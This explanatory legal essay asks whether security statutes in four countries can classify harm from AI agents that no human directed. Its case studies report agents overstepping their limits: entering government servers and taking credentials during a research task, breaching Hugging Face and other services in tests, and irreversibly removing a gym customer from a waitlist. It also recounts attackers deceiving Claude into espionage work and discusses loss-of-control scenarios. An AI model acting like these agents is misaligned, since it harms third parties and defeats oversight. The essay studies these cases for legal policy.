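# Can National Security Law Classify Harms from AI Agents Acting Without a Directing Human?

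## How security laws describe threats, and what changes when nobody gave the order

National security law deals with threats to the state and to the services its people depend on. It covers the statutes that set up intelligence agencies, the criminal law on spying and sabotage, surveillance rules and ministers' emergency powers. Legislators wrote most of it with people and governments in mind, such as a spy who passes documents to a foreign service or a saboteur who wrecks a power station.

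AI agents do not fit well with how security laws describe threats. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Undirected harm is harm that an AI agent causes without any person or state ordering, intending or knowingly allowing it. It is not obvious whether the law of Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States can classify such harm, or whether anyone then has lawful authority to respond.

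Three cases illustrate the question. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent on a research task entered non-public Australian government systems in June 2026. In the gym case, a Melbourne user asked an agent to book a class, and the agent bypassed the booking system's limits and removed another customer from a waiting list. In the hypothetical untraced-operator case, an agent on rented servers abroad disrupts a hospital network, and investigators cannot find an operator.

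### The three jobs of a security statute

"Is this a threat to national security?" looks like one question, but statutes use descriptions of threats for three different jobs.

Security laws do three jobs. First, they set an agency's mandate, which is the list of matters it may investigate or act on. An intelligence service whose mandate covers espionage and foreign interference, for example, has no authority to investigate a burst water main. Second, they create offences by making certain conduct punishable, usually with a required state of mind. Third, they grant response powers, which are legal authority to do something about a harm, such as search, intercept, give orders, seize or disable.

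Suppose a program of unknown origin stops the pumps at a water plant. The intelligence service may lack a mandate because nothing suggests that a foreign state is involved. Prosecutors may have an applicable offence, damaging a computer system, but no defendant who intended the damage. A utilities statute might still let a minister order the plant to disconnect its network based on the danger alone. Conversely, an agency may have a clear mandate to study a danger and report on it but no power to switch anything off.

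Officials need a response power because much of their response would otherwise be unlawful. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), an English court held that the King's messengers had trespassed when they searched a writer's house and took papers on a minister's warrant, because no law allowed the minister to issue it. The courts of all four countries inherited that principle. A government engineer who enters a private server to delete a running agent is likewise an intruder unless a law permits the entry.

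Some authority comes from outside statute. Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia still recognise the Crown's prerogative powers, a remnant of royal authority, over matters such as defence and foreign relations. The President of the United States draws executive power directly from the Constitution. But the Crown cannot use the prerogative to create a new crime, and a statute generally displaces the prerogative on the subject it covers. The President's authority is weakest when he or she acts against the will of Congress.

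### Definitions that turn on an actor, and definitions that turn on an effect

Two invented clauses show the choice a drafter faces. The first is actor-based, which means that it applies only if a certain kind of person or state acted, or acted with a certain purpose:

> "Threat to security" means an act by a person, on behalf of a foreign state, with the intention of disrupting an essential service.

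The second is effect-based. The damage or danger satisfies it, whoever or whatever was the cause:

> "Threat to security" means any event that seriously disrupts an essential service, or is likely to do so.

In the untraced-operator case, the first clause applies only if an official can establish several facts about somebody, and nobody has been identified. The second clause requires the official to know only what is happening to the hospital. But it would also cover a storm or a botched software update, which is a reason for caution before anyone attaches surveillance powers to it. Real statutes often mix the two types, defining one element by its effect and the next by its actor, so the distinction applies to each element of a definition rather than to a whole Act.

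### Where the human sits in a definition

Four elements of actor-based definitions imply a human: the word "person", a purpose or intention, a link to a foreign power, and the ordinary meaning of words such as "espionage".

Legislatures usually define "person" once, in a general statute on interpretation, and that definition applies across other statutes unless the context indicates otherwise. In the United Kingdom's *Interpretation Act 1978*, the word "includes a body of persons corporate or unincorporate". The FCA Handbook, the rulebook of the British financial regulator, explains this in its entry for *person* as a natural person, a legal person and, for example, a partnership. In the U.S. Code, *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth* extends both "person" and "whoever" to corporations, partnerships and several other bodies. In Australia, Queensland's *Acts Interpretation Act 1954*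 lists even "someone" and "no-one" among the expressions that cover a corporation as well as an individual. The federal interpretation statutes of Australia and Canada also include corporations.

These definitions of "person" list what the term includes, so in principle they leave room for other entities. That room is limited, because they extend the everyday meaning, a human being, only to groups of humans and the bodies that humans form. A running program does not resemble any of these.

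A lawyer who argued that an AI agent is a "person" would also have to overcome the existing law on AI. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, start from the distinction that most legal systems draw between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Humans are subjects, and so are companies, which are persons because the law makes them so. When an object causes harm, the law normally looks for a subject who is responsible, such as the maker of a faulty product or the owner of a dog that bites. If no subject is responsible, the law treats the event as an "act of god".

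Alexander and colleagues then surveyed how the law of civil wrongs, copyright law and AI safety rules classify AI systems. The safety rules include measures from Utah, Ohio and Idaho, US federal law and executive orders, the EU's AI Act, Canada's abandoned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Japanese guidelines for business and the OECD's principles. They found "almost universal agreement" that AI systems are objects. Any harm must therefore be attributed to a human or a company, even when a system "goes rogue", that is, acts in ways that neither its developers nor its users programmed or intended. Several of these measures are failed bills or voluntary guidance, and they are not security statutes. The survey is evidence of how lawmakers think about AI, but it is weaker than legal authority on what "person" means in an espionage act.

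The same survey turned up a drafting habit that matters for security law, which is regulating a machine's behaviour by describing a human's intention. A Texas statute of 2025 forbids a person to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Alexander and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't cover harmful output that nobody trained the system to produce.

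Alexander and colleagues think that making today's AI systems legal persons would not help, though they expect this to change for some more advanced systems. Developers copy, retrain and merge models, so it is unclear which copy would be the defendant, and an AI system with no assets could not compensate its victims. Personhood would help even less in security law, because the definition would still require a purpose, a foreign state, or both.

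Some legislatures have instead made it harder for people to avoid liability for harm caused by AI systems. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) reads the statute as codifying the simple chain of command, from developer to deployer to user, that is assumed in current discussion of AI liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. A rule like California's removes one defence, but it applies only when there is a defendant, and it cannot establish intent where nobody had any.

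Security definitions also often require a human state of mind, whether an aim to cause damage, a purpose of helping a foreign state, or knowledge that information is secret. A company that set its agent a research task may have had none of these. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise finds that ordinary hacking law presupposes a human who intended the break-in. According to an analysis of generative AI and criminal law in Just Security, an online law journal, harm can occur without a clearly blameworthy individual even when all the facts are known, while the law typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully.

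Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, whatever the owner intended. This is a good argument for liability based on carelessness, but it doesn't show that a definition requiring a hostile purpose is met, since someone who forgets a lock has no such purpose.

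Many definitions also require a link to a foreign power, in phrases such as "on behalf of" or "directed by". Those phrases describe a relationship between whoever carries out an act and a principal, the person, organisation or state that directs the act and on whose behalf it is done. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American legal definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Software cannot consent, so the word "agent" is misleading here. An AI agent can still be the instrument of a foreign state, as a missile can, but somebody has to show that the state used it. The nationality of the company that built the agent is not enough to show this, so an American firm's agent inside an Australian database is not automatically an act of the United States.

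Where a statute uses "espionage" or "sabotage" without defining it, courts begin with the word's ordinary meaning in context. Sabotage is deliberate damage, so a squirrel that shorts out a substation has not sabotaged the grid. An AI agent is harder to classify because it can plan. If it copies secret files because its task called for data, it has planned a route to the files and taken it, and an observer might well call that spying. Yet "espionage" suggests that somebody wanted the secrets because they were secret. A court could go either way, which makes it hard for an official to decide quickly whether the agency may open an investigation.

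### Four situations behind "the AI did it"

Public discussion tends to run together four situations that the law has reason to keep apart.

In the most familiar situation, a human directs the agent to do the harm. A criminal tells it to break into a bank, or an intelligence service points it at a ministry's email. The agent is then a tool. There is a person and a purpose behind the attack, and a foreign link if a state gave the order, even if investigators struggle to prove them. The American law firm Alston & Bird (2026) described earlier AI hacking as following explicit instructions from adversaries, with some human involvement throughout. It singled out the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by models that OpenAI was testing, because no malicious human apparently started it and no human reportedly directed the intrusion step by step. Existing categories can cover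 a directed attack, but undirected harm becomes a problem in the other three situations.

An agent can cause harm that nobody ordered when a person gives it a legitimate task and it uses unlawful means to complete it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, explains how this can happen without assuming that the agent is malicious. A system that pursues a set objective, with no representation of what its operator meant, will take any path that achieves the objective, even one that the operator never thought of and would have forbidden. The paper regards much of the resulting risk as a failure of containment and deployment, which any organisation can work on without owning a frontier model.

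These cases are hard to classify because a human gave an order, but the harm was not what they ordered. Someone who wants research done does not necessarily want a government system entered. On the facts given above, the Medicare case and the gym case both fit this description, though their stakes are very different. The absence of an order to cause the harm therefore cannot by itself identify a security threat, because that test would also include the loss of a place in a gym class.

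An identifiable developer or operator may also have lost control of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" for situations where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, any longer, and where people could win control back only at extreme cost or not at all. An agent that leaves its test environment but halts when an engineer ends the run does not meet that definition, even if the episode is alarming. A statute may also need to address cases between these two, in which an operator loses control for hours or days.

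Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider full loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be, with outcomes up to human extinction. The experts disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The assessment dates from February 2026, before the break-ins of that summer, so its finding that AI systems then posed no immediate risk of this kind should carry less weight now. It also distinguishes two causes of loss of control, which lawyers will want to keep separate. Someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case a human is to blame, or the system could be misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users.

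Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely establish what control is before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a hospital can lose control of its network to an intruding agent even though the company running the agent could still shut it down. That company could also lose track of one running copy while keeping full command of the underlying model. If a statute refers to "loss of control" without specifying whose control, and over what, the courts will have to decide.

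Finally, investigators may find no operator at all, as in the untraced-operator case. This is a gap in the evidence, from which they can infer little about the machine. A hostile intelligence service may be behind the attack, or a hobbyist who forgot to cancel a server, and the official facing a disrupted hospital cannot tell which. Courts have an old technique for dealing with property whose owner is missing. In actions *in rem*, which Alexander and colleagues illustrate with *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), a court takes authority over the property itself, so it can decide who may have it without finding the property at fault. The technique shows that legal power over a thing can exist before anyone finds the person responsible for it, but not that any security agency has such power over a running program, especially one on a server in another country.

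## Find out whether a person or state directed the system

A definition that requires a hostile purpose or a foreign state's involvement cannot apply without evidence of one, so classification starts with finding out who, if anyone, directed the system. This takes more steps with an AI agent than with a human hacker, who usually both has the purpose and carries out the act. With an agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have run it, and a customer may have typed the instruction, while the agent worked out the method itself.

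### The facts to establish, and who holds them

An investigator can take the facts in the order below, since each answer helps to locate the evidence for the next.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and account were involved? | Traces on the victim's server, matched to account activity | The victim, then the developer or hosting company |
| Who operated the agent? | Registration details, payments, server rental records | The developer, hosting company or bank |
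| What was the instruction? | The user's request, the standing instructions, the design of any test | The operator and the developer |
| Which safeguards were on? | Settings for filters, network limits and monitoring | Whoever ran the agent |
| What did the agent do beyond the instruction? | The log of its actions and reasoning, compared with the victim's own logs | The developer and the victim |
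| Who knew what, and when? | Alerts, internal messages, notices to victims | The developer, the operator and any agency they told |

The developer appears so often because the leading commercial models run on computers that it owns or rents. A user sends an instruction over the internet and the developer's system generates each step in reply, so the developer may have a full transcript. The victim sees only the requests that reached its own server, perhaps from an ordinary cloud address. In several of the main cases of 2026, the developer was also the operator because the agents were taking part in its internal tests, so one company held almost all the evidence about its own conduct. If somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, however, the developer may have no record at all.

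Investigators need the whole log rather than a sample, because many of the steps in an agent's break-in look harmless on their own. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, said the danger in a break-in last July came from a sequence in which the agent found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems while pursuing its assigned goal.

Whether the harm was undirected can depend on the answers to the questions about safeguards and knowledge. If managers knew that an agent was breaking into outside systems and left it running, they knowingly allowed the harm, even though nobody told it to break in.

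### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays the company's account. OpenAI gave its models research questions that they were supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and the model had difficulty finding the figure.

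Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a clearer account of what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. At around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, with figures on the national health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

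It then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, it also searched source code, and did all of this to find the figure it had originally been looking for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known time an AI agent has hacked a government website.

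OpenAI's review also found activity of varying seriousness at three other Australian bodies. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool, which supplies credentials to any visitor's browser, and retrieved configuration details and logs as well as public data. Agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, reported in *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) that by early October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site. An official should classify these events separately, since running commands on a government server is very different from downloading public tables.

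OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but the company told nobody in the Australian government for another four weeks. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a full account. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

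The notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

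The twelve days before Services Australia asked its first question also matter for classification, because only OpenAI could tell it what instruction the AI agent had received. The agency was checking the flaw in its server during that time, which was sensible. OpenAI's delay was much longer and has attracted most of the criticism.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". He said investigations were continuing with ASD's help, and that the portal held non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending. Smalley and Greig say the portal contained private information, but also report that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records.

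OpenAI changed its account of whether the model accessed credentials. In the September email, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had done so. In a statement later that month, which Gibson relays, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Credentials can open other systems, so an official who relied on the email alone would have underestimated the danger. Outsiders still cannot check much of this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings of a rapid review when it accepted the review's recommendations in November.

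Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon also called the breaches accidental. OpenAI's written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), uses the words "not authorised" instead. Kwon's is the stronger claim, because an act can be unauthorised and still directed, as when an employee orders something the company forbids. Neither statement establishes whether anyone at OpenAI foresaw that a model with internet access and reduced safeguards might do this.

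On the published evidence, OpenAI operated the agent and was the principal for the research task. Nothing published suggests that a person ordered the break-in or that any state was involved.

### The gym case

Here the operator was a customer rather than a developer. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system allowed. ASD published a notice about the incident the next day. According to ASD (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal.

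ASD calls this kind of unwanted shortcut "specification gaming". It advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, without broad access, and with a person reviewing and approving what they do.

The evidence is more scattered than in the Medicare case. The user knows what they asked for, the booking company can see which records changed, and whoever hosts the assistant may have a log of the steps it took in between. The exact wording of the request matters, because "Book me into Thursday's class" and "get me into Thursday's class whatever it takes" could lead an agent to the same result, but the second user comes closer to having allowed it. According to ASD's account, this user's request was closer to the first. Even so, a known person gave the agent its task, and the agent was acting on that person's behalf.

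### Other intrusions during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, announced that an attacker had broken into its systems. In its first account, which Scientific American quotes, Hugging Face attributed the campaign to an autonomous agent framework that carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments). It did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days after Hugging Face went public, by Smalley and Greig's count, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation.

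eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported at the end of July that the agent had also entered four accounts on four other services, using publicly exposed credentials. OpenAI published a technical report in August. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. This omission matters to an official because a model's reasoning is some of the best evidence of whether it was following an instruction or departing from one, and employees' messages may show what they knew. A separate report by the evaluation group METR, working with Redwood Research, did include some of the models' reasoning.

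Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic's agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which the company has not named. At the October hearing that Pearlman covered, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites.

The operator can also be a third company. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a mock target, and a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, so the model exploited a real website. People did instruct the model to break into a target,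 but it attacked the wrong one. An investigator who read only the instruction would have found what looked like an order to attack the real site.

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. They involve American as well as Australian government sites, and Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported a disclosure about several of them in September. The count covers only what one company looked for and chose to publish, so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

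### The Claude Code campaign had a principal

A person or state can still direct a highly automated operation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected that September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having its Claude models write and run software. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

People chose the roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Anthropic, including scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. The human operators stepped in at a few decision points, for example to approve moving from scouting to breaking in and to decide which data to take. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

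If Anthropic's attribution is right, this campaign is easy to classify as espionage, even though the AI system did far more of the work than the people. The classification depends on who selected the targets and for whom. The Medicare case differs on this point because OpenAI chose a research question and the agent found its own way to the server.

The campaign's operators broke the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive testing. Someone who read only a few of these instructions in a transcript might have concluded that a harmless test had gone wrong. Anthropic could see patterns across accounts that no single victim could see. But it published too little technical detail for outsiders to check the attribution, which some security researchers criticised at the time.

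### When nobody can find an operator

Suppose, in the hypothetical untraced-operator case, that hospital staff lose access to patient records and appointment systems. The hospital's security team traces the traffic to servers someone rented abroad, where software is issuing commands faster than a person could type them. The renter gave the hosting company a false name and paid in cryptocurrency. The agent copies itself to another host before anyone can examine the first.

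Several parts of this scenario already exist. Anyone can download a capable model and run it without an account at the company that made it, so there may be no developer with a transcript. Hosting companies differ in how carefully they check customers and how quickly they answer foreign police. The Hugging Face intruders used short-lived sandboxes and control servers that moved themselves between public services, and both make evidence disappear quickly. An operator could also lose interest or lose access and leave an agent running.

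Other facts make it less likely that this question will stay unanswered forever. Somebody has to keep paying for computing power or the servers stop. Renting, configuring and logging in to a machine all leave records, and investigators still use such records to catch human criminals who take great care to stay anonymous. The strongest models generally run through accounts that their developers can inspect. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the operator was identifiable and came forward itself.

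It seems most useful to treat "no known operator" as a stage that many investigations pass through. Hugging Face was at this stage for several days. A hospital might remain at it for months or never get past it, and would need help from the first day either way.

### The first hours of an investigation

At first, the victim of an undirected intrusion sees much the same evidence as the victim of a state or criminal attack: commands that nobody on the staff issued, stolen credentials, and traffic to unfamiliar servers. The speed and volume of the activity may suggest an AI agent, as Hugging Face suspected, but a foreign intelligence service could be running that agent. It is reasonable to start by assuming a human attacker, but that assumption can create a legal problem later.

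Suppose an intelligence service suspects a foreign state of attacking the hospital and obtains a warrant to intercept traffic to one of the rented servers. Four days later, a company abroad calls to say that the agent escaped from one of its tests. The suspicion that justified the warrant is gone, but the agent may still be running.

A warrant often remains in force only while the grounds for it exist. Under Australia's *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979*, the head of ASIO, the domestic security service, must end action under a warrant once satisfied that the grounds for issuing it no longer exist. Under the United Kingdom's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, officials must cancel an interception warrant that is no longer necessary on the relevant grounds. These rules are sensible protections against unjustified surveillance, but here they could end an agency's access to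 the traffic while the hospital is still in trouble.

The lapse would not normally make the earlier interception unlawful, and the agency might have other grounds for continuing. The agency can prepare for a lapse by recording which suspected fact each authority depends on, and by looking early for a second legal basis that does not require a hostile actor. Consent is the simplest. A hospital can let investigators examine its own network whoever the intruder is, and Services Australia could inspect its own server before deciding what kind of threat it faced. But the hospital's consent does not cover somebody else's server or the developer's logs.

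This problem did not arise in the Medicare case, because OpenAI named its own model in its first email. An agency that detects an intrusion itself will probably not start with that information.

### Where investigators can go wrong

A capable attack doesn't prove that a state is behind it, and AI agents have made it weaker evidence than it used to be. A long campaign across many systems once required a skilled team and somebody to pay it, but thousands of coordinated actions against Hugging Face came from agents in a company's evaluation. An investigator who still suspects a state should look for evidence linking it to the attack, such as targets that match the state's interests, data delivered to its officers, or payments from its accounts.

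Investigators can also accept "it went rogue" too early. The Australian government has already used similar language officially, referring to "a rogue AI agent" in a November media release that Bot Mutiny quotes. That description covers how the agent behaved but not who was running it, with which safeguards and with what knowledge. A developer under investigation has an interest in that description, even when it is accurate. When Citizen Digital reported on what OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company had not yet answered a request for details of what it knew. Until investigators have the instruction, the full log and the relevant internal messages, "undirected" is a working hypothesis.

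Finally, investigators can wrongly conclude that an agent had no operator because nobody intended harm. OpenAI, Irregular and the gym customer all appear to have intended no harm, but each was running an agent or had set one to work. This doesn't settle whether a prosecutor could charge any of them. An operator who meant no harm may still be able to stop the agent, preserve its logs and tell the victim what the agent took, so officials should start looking for the operator immediately.

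## Check the mandates of the security agencies in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

A domestic security service can investigate an intrusion, or look for the operator behind it, only if the case falls within its legal mandate. An official with a report of an intrusion therefore has to compare the facts with the wording of that service's Act. The three services are the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) and the United Kingdom's Security Service (MI5). They collect intelligence and advise their governments, but they cannot arrest anyone.

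All three mandates include sabotage, but none of the Acts defines it. When nobody ordered an attack, sabotage is usually the category most likely to bring it within the mandate.

### Canada: four kinds of threat

The *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985), first passed in 1984, defines "threats to the security of Canada" in four paragraphs. The definition opens with "means", which makes the list complete, so CSIS cannot treat something as a threat merely because it is dangerous. The table marks the words in each paragraph that suggest a human or a state.

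| Limb | Subject | Words that suggest a human or a state |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Espionage and sabotage, and activities that support them | "espionage" and "sabotage" themselves; "directed toward", for supporting activities only |
| (b) | Foreign influenced activities that harm Canada's interests | "foreign influenced"; perhaps "clandestine or deceptive" |
| (c) | Serious violence for a cause | "directed toward"; "for the purpose of achieving" |
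| (d) | Undermining or overthrowing the constitutional system | "directed toward"; "intended ultimately to lead to" |

Limb (a) does not specify an actor. It covers espionage or sabotage that is "against Canada" or "detrimental to the interests of Canada", and an official can show detriment by pointing to the damage. Whether it covers harm from an AI agent acting without a directing human therefore depends on whether the words "espionage" and "sabotage" imply someone who intended the act.

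"Directed toward" can describe either where something is heading or what somebody is trying to achieve. Limb (d) covers activities "directed toward or intended ultimately to lead to" the violent overthrow of the constitutional system. Courts presume that legislators do not use redundant words, so a lawyer could argue that "directed toward" must include something unintended. But the French text, which has equal authority, describes activities whose immediate or ultimate goal ("but immédiat ou ultime") is overthrow. That suggests the English wording distinguishes immediate aims from ultimate ones, and that both expressions require an aim.

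Limb (c) is clearer, since the violence must have the purpose of achieving a political, religious or ideological objective. AI agents may have goals in some sense, but that would do little to bring them within limbs (c) and (d), which specify what the goal has to be. The agent in the Medicare case was looking for a figure for spending on skin medicines. No one would need to settle whether software can have purposes unless an agent took up a political cause.

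That leaves limb (b), which is more promising than it looks. It uses the phrase "foreign influenced", which is looser than "foreign state" and, unlike that term, isn't defined in the Act. An American company's agent inside a Canadian server is under foreign influence in a sense. CSIS would also have to show that the activity harmed Canadian interests, and either that it was clandestine or deceptive or that it involved a threat to a person. The difficulty is the word "influenced", which suggests that somebody abroad shaped the activity for some purpose in Canada. A company that set a research question and did not know where its agent had gone doesn't fit that description well.

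In 2023 four master's students at the University of British Columbia, including Xu and Qereshniku, examined the definition for CSIS in *Understanding National Security Threats Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They drew on 11 interviews with people in government, universities and business, including CSIS employees, and found that AI makes it harder for CSIS to decide which limb of the definition applies. The Act does not mention cyber threats, the limbs overlap, and AI-enabled activity can develop faster than an agency can establish who is behind it. In their example, bots spread a surge of disinformation on a social media platform, which might trigger disruptive events in Canada. It is unclear when the surge becomes a threat, which limb it falls under, or how CSIS would establish that the influence is foreign.

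These difficulties involve human adversaries who use AI. Xu and colleagues excluded AI itself as a threat from their study, citing section 12 of the Act, which requires CSIS to collect information about "activities" that it suspects on reasonable grounds of constituting threats. The word "activities" does not obviously exclude what a machine does, so the exclusion looks more like a sensible limit for a student project than a legal finding. However, CSIS staff guided the project, which suggests that they did not find the limit odd.

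The students borrowed a much wider definition of national security than the statutory one. Theirs covers anything that could significantly affect Canadians' health, safety or prosperity, or the working of their governments, so it includes a hospital network failure, whoever caused it. Doubts about the statutory definition also affect the federal Emergencies Act, which uses it for one type of emergency. Parliament widened the statutory definition in 2001 by adding religious and ideological objectives to limb (c), which had covered only political ones.

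### Australia: a closed list with detailed definitions

Section 4 of the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* defines "security" as the protection of the country and its people from espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, promotion of communal violence, attacks on Australia's defence system, and acts of foreign interference. Australian lawyers call these the heads of security. The list is again complete, but here Parliament also defined most of its items.

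An activity is an act of foreign interference only if a foreign power carries it on, directs or subsidises it, actively collaborates in it, or has someone carry it on for that power. A foreign power is a foreign government, an entity that a foreign government directs or controls, or a foreign political organisation. No published evidence shows that OpenAI is any of these, so this head does not cover the Medicare case.

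Parliament defined attacks on the defence system as activities that "are intended to, and are likely to," obstruct the armed forces or other work for the defence or safety of the country. An activity must meet both tests. If an agent disabled an air force scheduling system while searching for a data table, its activity would be likely to obstruct the armed forces but would fall outside the definition because the obstruction was not intended.

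The definition of politically motivated violence uses "or" instead. It includes violence or unlawful harm "intended or likely to achieve a political objective", so an official need not prove intention if the political result is likely. This is the only defined head that an undirected act might satisfy on its wording. For example, an agent might corrupt an electoral roll during a data-cleaning job, put voters at risk of harm in the confusion, and force a postponement that one party had been demanding. A court would have to decide whether an objective must belong to somebody, and whether harm is "unlawful" if nobody is legally answerable for it. The argument could be made, but few real incidents would come close to supporting it. Other parts of the same definition refer to criminal offences, including terrorism offences, and so carry over whatever state of mind those offences require.

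Promotion of communal violence covers activities "directed to promoting violence" between groups of people, which presents much the same problem as Canada's "directed toward".

Of the six heads, only espionage and sabotage have no definitions. The phrase "whether directed from, or committed within, Australia or not", at the end of the list, applies to all six. The phrase is about geography, but the verbs "directed" and "committed" suggest that the harms are things people do, unlike natural events such as floods.

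#### How Parliament added a head in 2010

Parliament has extended the list when a new concern did not fit. In 2010, a law aimed mainly at people smuggling added "the protection of Australia's territorial and border integrity from serious threats". The existing categories did not clearly cover smugglers, who generally work for money, are not spies, seldom want to change a government's policy, and often have no connection with a foreign power.

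The 2010 head in the ASIO Act is useful to a drafter because it covers serious threats to the border without specifying who or what causes them. It is in a separate paragraph from the original six heads, so the words "directed from, or committed within" do not apply to it. Since the Act already contains this effect-based head, adding a comparable one for essential services would not be a radical change of form.

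Applying the border head itself to AI agents would be a stretch. An agent that disabled customs or visa systems might threaten border integrity, but one that enters a Medicare server from abroad crosses a border only figuratively.

#### The 2026 extension of compulsory questioning

ASIO can also obtain warrants that compel people to answer questions or hand over records. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security said that, until 2026, warrants for adults were available only for espionage, politically motivated violence and foreign interference. The bill it examined extended them to all the heads of security, including sabotage and border integrity. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026), Parliament passed the bill on 20 August 2026, after the government dropped its plan to make the powers permanent.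 The powers expire three years after the new law commences.

The person being questioned need not be a suspect. The Attorney-General must have reasonable grounds to believe that the warrant will substantially help collect important intelligence on one of the listed matters, and must find it reasonable to issue the warrant given other ways of getting the information. Someone who refuses to answer faces up to five years in prison. People cannot refuse because an answer might incriminate them, although prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial.

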